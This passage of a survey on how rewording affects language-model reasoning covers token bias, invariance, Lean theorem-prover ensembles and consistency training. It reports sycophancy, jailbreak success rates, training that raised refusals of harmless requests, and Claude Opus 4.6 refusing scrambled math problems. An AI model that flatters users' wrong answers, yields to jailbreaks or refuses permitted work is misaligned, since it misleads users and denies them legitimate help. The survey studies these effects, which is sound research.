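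Of these explanations, only memorisation and reliance on surface patterns count against the system's reasoning. A system that recalls the answer to a published problem but fails every new wording could never solve the problem, and the new wordings only reveal this.

A faulty paraphrase can easily look like a failure of reasoning. In a problem from *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025), 20, 60, 80 and 40 popcorn kernels pop in successive half-minutes. Once the pan is off the heat, a quarter as many pop as "in the final 30 seconds of cooking", which makes 10 more and 210 in total. The reordered version puts this sentence straight after the 60 kernels and changes "final" to "past". DeepSeek-V3 took a quarter of 60 instead of 40 and answered 215. Yao and colleagues present this as a failure caused by reordering, but "the past 30 seconds" could reasonably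 mean the half-minute just described.

Running out of tokens can also look like a failure of reasoning. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B their problems about the order of people in a queue, with reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens. When the model finished both versions of a problem, its answers agreed 99.9% of the time. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowered the figure to 75.4%.

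*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) controlled for chance and faulty paraphrases by removing the randomness from 13 models' answers and strictly checking that rewordings were equivalent. The models were still substantially inconsistent on factual and mathematical questions. Wording is therefore the likely cause, but the result doesn't show whether it affected the models' reasoning or something else.

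### Linda, Bob and token bias

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to test for surface patterns directly in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They say a model has "token bias" if changing some of a problem's words, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

Many of their problems imitate one that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is single, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? People tend to choose the feminist bank teller, although two things can't be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

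Jiang and colleagues tested six hypotheses on nine models. Each time, they assumed that rewording the problems would make a genuine reasoner lose about as many correct answers as it gained, and they used McNemar's test to look for an imbalance. The table shows GPT-4o's results with the simplest prompt they used for each hypothesis.

| Change | Expected effect on accuracy | Problems | Right only before | Right only after |
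|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extra event no longer fits the person's description | Rise | 400 | 5 | 360 |
| A solved example in the prompt is about Bob instead of Linda | Fall | 500 | 14 | 18 |
| An ordinary name replaces a celebrity's | Rise | 100 | 3 | 19 |
| Synonyms replace "all" and "some" | Fall | 200 | 24 | 2 |
| Respected institutions vouch for the premises | Either | 200 | 63 | 2 |
| The prompt includes a hint | Rise | 800 | 8 | 262 |

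They concluded that models' success on such problems depends largely on recognising superficial patterns, and that language models are "not yet genuine reasoners".

The results are strong evidence that irrelevant content swayed these models. GPT-4o went from wrong to right on 360 of 400 problems when the extra event stopped fitting the description. However, the Linda problem is famous because people make the same mistake, and people also do better with hints, so these results can't distinguish models from human reasoners.

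Some of the other evidence is weaker than the conclusions drawn from it. Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected the hypothesis of genuine reasoning in every test with celebrity names, but their table shows a rejection in only 19 of 54. Mentioning respected institutions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy but raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy, with 49 wrong answers becoming right and no right answers becoming wrong. The problems about "all" and "some" followed a single invalid pattern ("All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly"), so the right answer was always "no". Any wording that made a model more likely to answer "no" would therefore have seemed to improve its reasoning.

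They also let one failure outweigh any number of successes. When the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on the 400 problems, whether or not the extra event fitted the description. Jiang and colleagues replied that its failures with other prompts were enough to show it was not a genuine reasoner. A more natural conclusion is that GPT-4o could apply the rule about conjunctions but often didn't unless something prompted it to.

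### Inside three small models

Examining a model's internal computations might show where a rewording disrupts its reasoning. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, took 677 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and either changed the names or rewrote the numbers, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They gave the original and reworded problems to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the flip rates.

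| Model | New names | Rewritten numbers | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are surprisingly high. If Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 63.1% of problems, it solved at least 63.1% in the original wording and at most 36.9% after the numbers were rewritten, a net loss of at least 26 points. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of a Mistral and a Qwen model of this size by only 6 to 10 points. The tasks differ, but such a large loss from writing "5 dollars" for "$5" is a reason to recheck the rewritten problems and how the researchers extracted the answers. Han and colleagues report neither the models' overall accuracy nor how often a wrong answer became right.

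They then worked out which token each model would have produced if it had stopped at each of its layers, the successive stages at which it processes text. On problems where the answer flipped, the predictions for the two wordings diverged about two layers earlier than on the others. This is a weak signal. In a random pair of one flipped and one stable problem, the flipped one would show the earlier divergence only 54–61% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

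Next they copied the model's internal state from the original problem into its run on the reworded one, one layer at a time. This technique, called activation patching, restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flipped problems for Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful difference apparently passes through particular layers in Llama, where patching can intercept it, and is more spread out in the other two models.

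That doesn't establish what kind of mistake the models made. The copied state comes from a run where the model got the problem right, so it may restore a correct reading of the text, a correct calculation, or both. Han and colleagues also examined only the point where the model gives its answer, and they acknowledge that the wording may have affected the model earlier, during the written steps.

### Do stronger models have the same weakness?

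The flip rates in *Fragile Reasoning* don't apply to the strongest models, which lost at most a few points when other researchers changed the names or stories in much harder problems. Han and colleagues studied only small models, so nobody has shown whether the internal patterns they found also occur in the strongest ones.

Some newer models still rely on familiar patterns. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without reasoning. Nearly all solved famous probability puzzles almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same puzzles appeared in a different story. Models without reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models could name the original puzzle even in the new stories, and some of the drop may have occurred because those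 stories were harder to follow.

Their version of the Monty Hall problem gives clearer evidence. In the classic problem, a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that he knows has no car behind it, and the player does better by switching to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the player wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, and it is the ordinary one. There are three equally likely cases to consider:

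- If the player's door hides the special sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it.

The player's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car, so staying wins two-thirds of the time. Several models answered "switch". Reliance on a surface pattern is the best explanation, because anyone who suspected the models of reciting the classic solution could have predicted that exact mistake.

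Longer reasoning doesn't seem to remove every effect of wording either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families, using short scenarios with and without a detail designed to bias the response. The reasoning model was no less biased in any family, and no model's bias reliably shrank with longer reasoning. On the queue problems, by contrast, more reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.4's inconsistency on all but the longest queues. The difference may arise because a model can check a deduction step by step but has no comparable way to check a rating on a scale.

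### Must a reasoner be invariant?

The claim that a system is not reasoning because its answers are inconsistent is easiest to defend if invariance is part of what reasoning is. On this view, reasoning means responding to the logic of a problem, so a system whose answers depend on anything else is not reasoning. Jiang and colleagues start from a version of this idea, although they allow a reasoner to make random slips.

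If reasoning had to be unaffected by irrelevant changes in how a problem is presented, even people wouldn't count as reasoning. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the worse of two pairs of bets unless they saw the totals, and people took far longer over some versions of a puzzle about monsters and globes than over others. It would be odd to say that people who solve a hard version of a puzzle aren't reasoning because they would have found another version easier.

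Models' success in advanced mathematics is also hard to reconcile with this view, because a model can't produce a new result just by reciting an old proof. Avena and colleagues, who doubt that current models are genuine probabilistic reasoners, acknowledge that models have excelled in high-level competitions and contributed to mathematical research. One of their examples is a paper OpenAI released in May 2026 about sets of points in the plane with many pairs exactly one unit apart.

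New results in mathematics are strong evidence that models can reason, but not that they would reason correctly about every wording of an easier problem. A search for a proof can succeed despite many failed attempts, because a checker discards the bad ones and a single success is enough. The models behind these results also seem unlikely to be perfectly invariant, since even the strongest models in the rewriting experiments changed some of their answers.

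The weaker claim that reasoning requires some invariance is more plausible. If a model's answers to the pens problem varied haphazardly with the owner's name, we would have no reason to say that it multiplies the boxes by the pens and subtracts the gift. But the weaker claim allows for degrees of invariance. A system can apply a method reliably to short problems but not to long ones, or handle new names but not negations.

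Jiang and Zhai measure such degrees by plotting how often a model solves both versions of a problem as the queue gets longer, but they reserve "competence" for models that correctly answer every problem of a given kind in every equivalent wording. Hardly anyone could meet this standard on a large set of problems. A reasoner that is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 problems. Jiang and Zhai themselves warn against concluding that a model has no useful reasoning ability because it fails on their problems.

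More invariance doesn't always mean better reasoning. When Jiang and Zhai disabled some components of Qwen3-8B, its answers to paired problems agreed more often (up from 81% to 93%), but its accuracy fell on both versions.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long used "competence" in another sense. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it on a particular occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

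Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence in machines. He took his method from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting normally, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

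Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Fair comparisons sometimes require restricting people's answers instead. An image classifier labelled a pattern of grey bars a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but it could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people labels from the same list, the people agreed with the classifier more often than expected by chance.

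Language models can also have abilities that don't show in their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't respond in the format a test requires but assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. In the queue problems, Jiang and Zhai could read the correct answer from Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity on short queues even though its responses were biased. The model evidently contained the information, though this doesn't prove that it could have used it.

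A model's defenders could excuse any failure as a problem of performance. To avoid this, they should name the obstacle they blame, remove it and test the model again. When Jiang and Zhai replaced words such as "in front of" and "behind" with invented ones, the Qwen models might have failed only because they didn't know that the two invented words were opposites. But even when the prompt explained this, the models' answers to paired problems agreed little more than chance would predict. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the next test would remove that restriction.

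Critics of models can make the opposite mistake and assume that a failed test always means a missing ability, an error described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the double standard of dismissing people's mistakes as slips while counting every mistake a model makes. However, the psychologist Keith Stanovich found that slips, limited mental capacity, misread questions and the wrong standard of rationality explain only some of people's departures from the norm.

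### Sorting failures by cause

Whether a changed answer is a failure of reasoning therefore depends on its cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Failure of reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the test | The statements differ in meaning, or repeated runs differ just as much | No |
| Failure to read or respond | The system can't restate the problem, refuses, or runs out of tokens | No, though users may still care |
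| Slip in execution | The method is right but a calculation is wrong | Only in a broad sense |
| Misinterpretation | The system correctly solves a different problem | Only if the interpretation is unreasonable |
| Irrelevant cue | The system recites a familiar solution or favours one answer regardless of content | Yes, on the problems affected |

A mistake can fit more than one row. For example, a model that overlooks a contradictory premise may have misread the problem or recited a solution to a similar one, and only its written steps or further tests could show which.

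The small model phi-2 lost accuracy on the new versions of GSM-Symbolic problems only when it did its own arithmetic, so its losses were mostly due to mistakes in carrying out the calculations.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on scrambled competition problems mostly because it refused to answer. This may show that the model is too cautious, but it does not show that the model is weak at mathematics.

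Claude Haiku 4.5 often rejected true theorems after they were reworded, probably because it tends to answer "FALSE" when a statement looks unfamiliar. If so, it relied on an irrelevant cue, and those changed answers count as failures of reasoning. One could check this by asking Haiku to prove each reworded theorem or give a counterexample. If it then proved the theorems it had rejected, its errors would come from how it reaches quick verdicts, not from an inability to follow the mathematics.

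## Can a reasoner be made less sensitive to wording?

In 1947, Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch asked how a network of neurons could recognise a chord in any key, or a shape of any size in any position. They proposed two mechanisms, which *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) restates in modern notation. A network can combine its responses to all the transformed versions of its input, or it can use feedback to bring the input into a standard form and respond only to that, much as an animal turns its eyes to centre an object. Both ideas also apply to reworded problems. A third option is to train a model on many wordings, so that it needs no extra steps to answer a question.

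### Averaging and standard forms

Let φ(x) be a number that depends on the statement x, such as the probability that a reasoner answers 7. For a finite transformation group G with |G| members, the average over all versions of the statement is

Φ(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ φ(g·x),

where the sum runs over every transformation g in G. Now replace x with a reworded statement h·x, so that the terms become φ(gh·x). As g runs through the group, gh also takes each value in the group exactly once, because h has an inverse. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, and Φ(h·x) = Φ(x).

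The pens problem has four versions, since the names Anna and Maria can be swapped and so can the two facts. Suppose a reasoner gives the correct answer, 7, with probability 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% on these versions. A system that picks one of the four at random before answering is right 70% of the time, whichever version it receives. It is exactly invariant and needs only one run, but accuracy on the easiest version falls from 90% to 70%. A majority vote over all four versions is also invariant. It takes four runs and can raise accuracy, but it can also amplify an error that the versions share, as it did when models looked for closed loops in networks. When a problem has a very large number of versions, a system can only sample some of them, so its invariance is approximate.

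The other route is to estimate which transformation produced the statement and undo it. If ĝ(x) is the estimate, the standard form is

C(x) = ĝ(x)⁻¹·x.

If transforming the problem by h also multiplies the estimate by h, so that ĝ(h·x) = hĝ(x), then C(h·x) = ĝ(x)⁻¹h⁻¹h·x = C(x), and the reasoner receives the same text for every version. A program could, for example, always call the owner of the pens Anna and mention the boxes first. The reasoner then needs to run only once, but its accuracy depends on which version the programmer chose as the standard. In the example, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

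Dehghani points out that some objects have several equally good standard forms, and that a tiny change can make the estimate jump from one form to another. For example, a rule that orders people by how many pens they own doesn't determine the order of two people who own the same number.

Averaging, however, can discard information the task needs. If the group wrongly includes swapping two events whose order matters, such as giving away half the pens and buying 4 more, the average will be the same for both orders even though the correct answers differ.

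### Several versions of one theorem

Theorem provers are a good place to try these ideas, because Lean can check both the rewrites and the proofs. Olejniczak and colleagues built the miniF2F-rw benchmark from 488 competition problems stated in Lean. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem and kept those for which they could obtain a Lean certificate that the original and the rewrite imply each other. To make it harder for a certificate to ignore one of the versions, they built each certificate part by part. The original's assumptions had to imply each assumption of the rewrite, and the rewrite's conclusion had to imply the original's. The resulting benchmark has about 5,700 statements.

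They first gave three provers eight attempts at each problem, either all on the original or all on one randomly chosen rewrite. The rewrites lowered the share of problems proved by 2.0 to 7.3 percentage points. They also tested two provers that reason at length before writing a proof, and one of the first three in a mode that does the same. With one attempt per problem, these lost 2.8 to 4.7 points.

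Their remedy, the rewriting ensemble, divides N attempts equally among K versions and accepts any proof that passes Lean's check. Adding the rewriting steps to the front turns it into a proof of the original. If s(T) is the chance of proving version T in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the ensemble's chance of success is

1 − E[(1 − s(T₁))^(N/K) × … × (1 − s(T_K))^(N/K)],

where E is the average over the possible choices of versions.

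Suppose a prover has eight attempts at a theorem with two versions, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0 on one version and 0.5 on the other. If it uses all eight on a version picked at random, it picks the one it can't prove half the time, so its chance of success is about 50%. If it makes four attempts on each version, it fails only when all four attempts on the easier one fail, so its chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If it knew in advance which version was easier, it could use all eight attempts on that one and succeed 99.6% of the time.

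The table shows the share of problems in the benchmark's test half that the first three provers solved in 64 attempts, without reasoning at length.

| Prover | Original only | One random rewrite | Eight versions from the benchmark | Original and seven new rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 67.6% |

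Both kinds of ensemble beat a single random rewrite, but they don't always beat the original wording. Olejniczak and colleagues prove that spreading attempts over more versions never lowers the expected success rate if no version is more promising than another in advance. In practice, these provers tend to do better on the original wording, so moving attempts to other versions can lower their success rate.

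A program generates the new rewrites in the last column by applying equations and equivalences from Lean's library. GPT-5.4 turns the results into properly written theorem statements, for less than a cent per problem, and the program keeps the seven whose text has the highest probability under the prover. The method therefore draws on both of the 1947 routes, combining several versions of each problem and bringing the problem closer to a familiar form.

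The largest gain came on a separate set of inequalities, where the ensemble, with 64 attempts, raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on the transformed versions from 37.3% to 45.5%. Its score on the originals fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. The transformed inequalities share the structure of the originals but are not strictly equivalent to them, so some of the remaining gap between the two scores may reflect a real difference in difficulty.

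Olejniczak and colleagues also prove that the ensemble satisfies success invariance in the limit, as the number of versions and the number of attempts on each go to infinity. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in the limit every theorem's success rate is 100% if the prover has any chance on some version that the rewriting can reach, and 0% otherwise. As they acknowledge, the success rate from repeated attempts on a single wording also approaches 100% if the prover has any chance on that wording. The practical case for the ensemble therefore rests on its results with limited attempts.

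It also depends on having a checker. Suppose the two versions in the example were word problems, and the reasoner always gave the same wrong answer to the harder one. If it made four attempts at each and couldn't recognise the right answer, it would have to choose the most common one. The right answer could at best tie with the wrong one, four to four, which would happen one time in 16. The eight attempts would therefore almost always fail, although they succeed 94% of the time with a checker.

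### Translation into Lean

Ordinary word problems can have a checker too if a model first translates them into Lean. Translation is also a way of reaching a standard form, because two paraphrases that lead to the same Lean statement give the prover the same task. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, built a system that works in stages:

1. A model solves the problem in ordinary language and proposes an answer.
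2. A second model writes a Lean statement asserting that this answer is correct.
3. A judge, also a language model, checks that the statement matches the original problem.
4. A prover writes a proof, and Lean checks it.
5. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault, and the system goes back to the solver or the prover.

MAGENTA was tested on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME competition and on paraphrases of them. Without MAGENTA, the small model K2-Horizon-7B scored 80% on the originals and 70% on the paraphrases, and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B scored 90% and 86.7%. With it, both models scored 100% on both sets.

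Without MAGENTA, the models' scores drop by three problems and one problem, so chance could explain the drops. With MAGENTA, every answer is right, so the scores are the same, but much of that success probably comes from retrying until a proof passes. A simpler system that generated new proofs without using Lean's error messages solved 29 of the 30 original problems.

Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the Lean statement. Whether that statement matches the problem depends on the translator and the judge, both of which read ordinary language and could be sensitive to its wording. In a separate test, Leang and colleagues removed the judge's check of the statement. The system then certified answers to 11 problems, and 5 were wrong. With the check, it certified answers to 19, all of them correct.

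All this takes far more computation than asking a model once. K2-Horizon-7B needed five rounds of mathematical correction on average for the AIME problems. One translation model needed about 120 attempts to produce an acceptable statement for every problem, although a stronger one needed at most six.

### Training on many wordings

Training requires work up front, but the trained model can then answer each question in one run. However, training does not guarantee invariance, even to the kinds of change in the training data.

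*EvolProver* (2025) describes a prover trained partly on equivalent rewrites of Lean problems and on versions in other domains and at other levels of difficulty. The prover outperformed versions of itself trained with only some or none of these additions, in some cases by more than 10 points. On the inequalities, it solved 52.2% of the originals and 34.0% of the transformed problems in 32 attempts, a ratio of 65%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a ratio of only 54% but solved more problems of both kinds (64.8% and 34.8%), so a higher ratio can simply reflect a lower score on the originals. The ensemble raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on the transformed problems to 40.8% with the same number of attempts and no retraining.

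A different approach needs no answer key. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained models to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as they would without it. The cue might be a user's remark that they like answer A, which can lead a model to agree even when A is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. It might also be a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

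They compared two versions of the method. In the first, the model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to produce the same answer to the prompt with the cue. The second works on the model's internal activity and minimises the average of

‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. The average runs over all the model's layers and over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

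Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. Training the model to match answers worked better against jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Across two tests of such requests, the model answered 75.5% after this training and 88.3% after training to match internal activity.

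### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat its answer to one wording of a problem when it sees other wordings. If a model is right on 80% of clean prompts and 60% of prompts with cues, perfectly copying its clean-prompt answers would raise the 60% to 80% but no further. When the answer to the clean prompt is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake, even if it had been right with the cue. The two answers then agree, so comparing them no longer reveals the error. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts, and they filtered their jailbreak data for this reason.

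An experiment with a different kind of training shows that consistency can grow faster than accuracy. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Python programs. They tested the models on 1,121 problems from GSM8K and on 6,701 variants with new numbers. Each variant needs the same program as the original problem apart from the numbers, so the test measures whether a model applies one method reliably.

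Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83.6% to 88.2% on the originals and from about 69% to 75% on the variants, so the gap between them narrowed only from 14.4 to 13.7 points. The model still became much more consistent across versions of a problem. The table gives the number of problems of each kind, inferred from the published scores and error counts.

| Result for Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | After training |
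|---|---|---|
| Right on the original and every variant | 506 | 776 |
| Right on the original, wrong on at least one variant | 431 | 213 |
| Wrong on the original, right on at least one variant | 167 | 87 |
| Wrong on the original and every variant | 17 | 45 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models "learn to fail the same way". The last row supports this, since the number of problems the model always got wrong more than doubled. But the number it always got right rose by 270, a much larger increase.

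The gap also depends on scoring. The counts in the table allow for automatic rounding, as when a program returns 3.25 for a number of taxis. Rounding appears to have narrowed the gap from 7.6 to 5.2 points. The answer key is also wrong for about 8% of the variants, which would lower even a perfect solver's score, though Zhou and colleagues found that removing these variants made only a modest difference.

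The improvement did not carry over to other settings. When the trained model explained its solutions in words instead of writing programs, the number of problems where it solved the original but missed a variant fell only from 611 to 586. Its accuracy on harder competition problems fell slightly. The training seems to have made the model better at writing a particular kind of program without making its reasoning more consistent in general.

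### Learning to ignore too much

A model can also become insensitive to changes that matter. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) looked for this in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compared four kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues had tested. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and the cues were bare suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B".

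On questions that a model got wrong by itself, the suggestion was either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training greatly reduced both rates, by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for right suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

The training encourages the model to ignore cues, because ignoring a cue is the surest way to give the same answer with and without it. This was also a sensible policy on the training questions. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (20%) were right, compared with the 25% expected from random guesses among four options. A model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to be able to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one when neither comes with a reason. Ignoring suggestions becomes a problem if the model later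 meets users who know more than it does, or who give good reasons. Gupta and colleagues cite other research in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing their answers for good reasons.

The models also did not learn to ignore suggestions in general. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When suggestions came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong suggestions. Varying the position during training made one of the other methods work for suggestions at the end too, but on Llama it halved that method's effect on suggestions at the start.

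One method for training models to ignore suggested answers appeared to work partly because the model became biased towards a single answer. The method, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing an option about as often when the prompt suggests it as when it does not. After this training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C, even if it has not learned to ignore them.

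Consistency training can even strengthen the behaviour it should remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, and that the increase was statistically significant for the method that matches internal activity.

One way to reduce these risks is to include changes that matter in the training data and reward correct answers rather than unchanged ones. Gupta and colleagues describe a study that trained models on suggestions that were right half the time, and the models still performed well when the suggestion was right. When Tong and colleagues mixed incomplete problems into a model's training, the model became much better at asking for missing information and lost little accuracy on complete problems. Researchers can then use the converse test, in which a small edit changes the correct answer, to check whether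 the model still responds to what matters.

Another way is to teach a model how its response should change when a problem is reformulated. Bouaneni and colleagues did this for mixed-integer programs, using a network that describes each variable in a problem with a list of numbers. Adding a redundant limit should not change the description of x, but substituting 10 − y for x should, so a second network learns to predict the new description from the old one and the substitution. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the new description than predictions made from the wrong substitution are, which discourages the first network from discarding information about the change. This is possible because the effect of each substitution is known exactly, but nobody has comparable rules for paraphrases.
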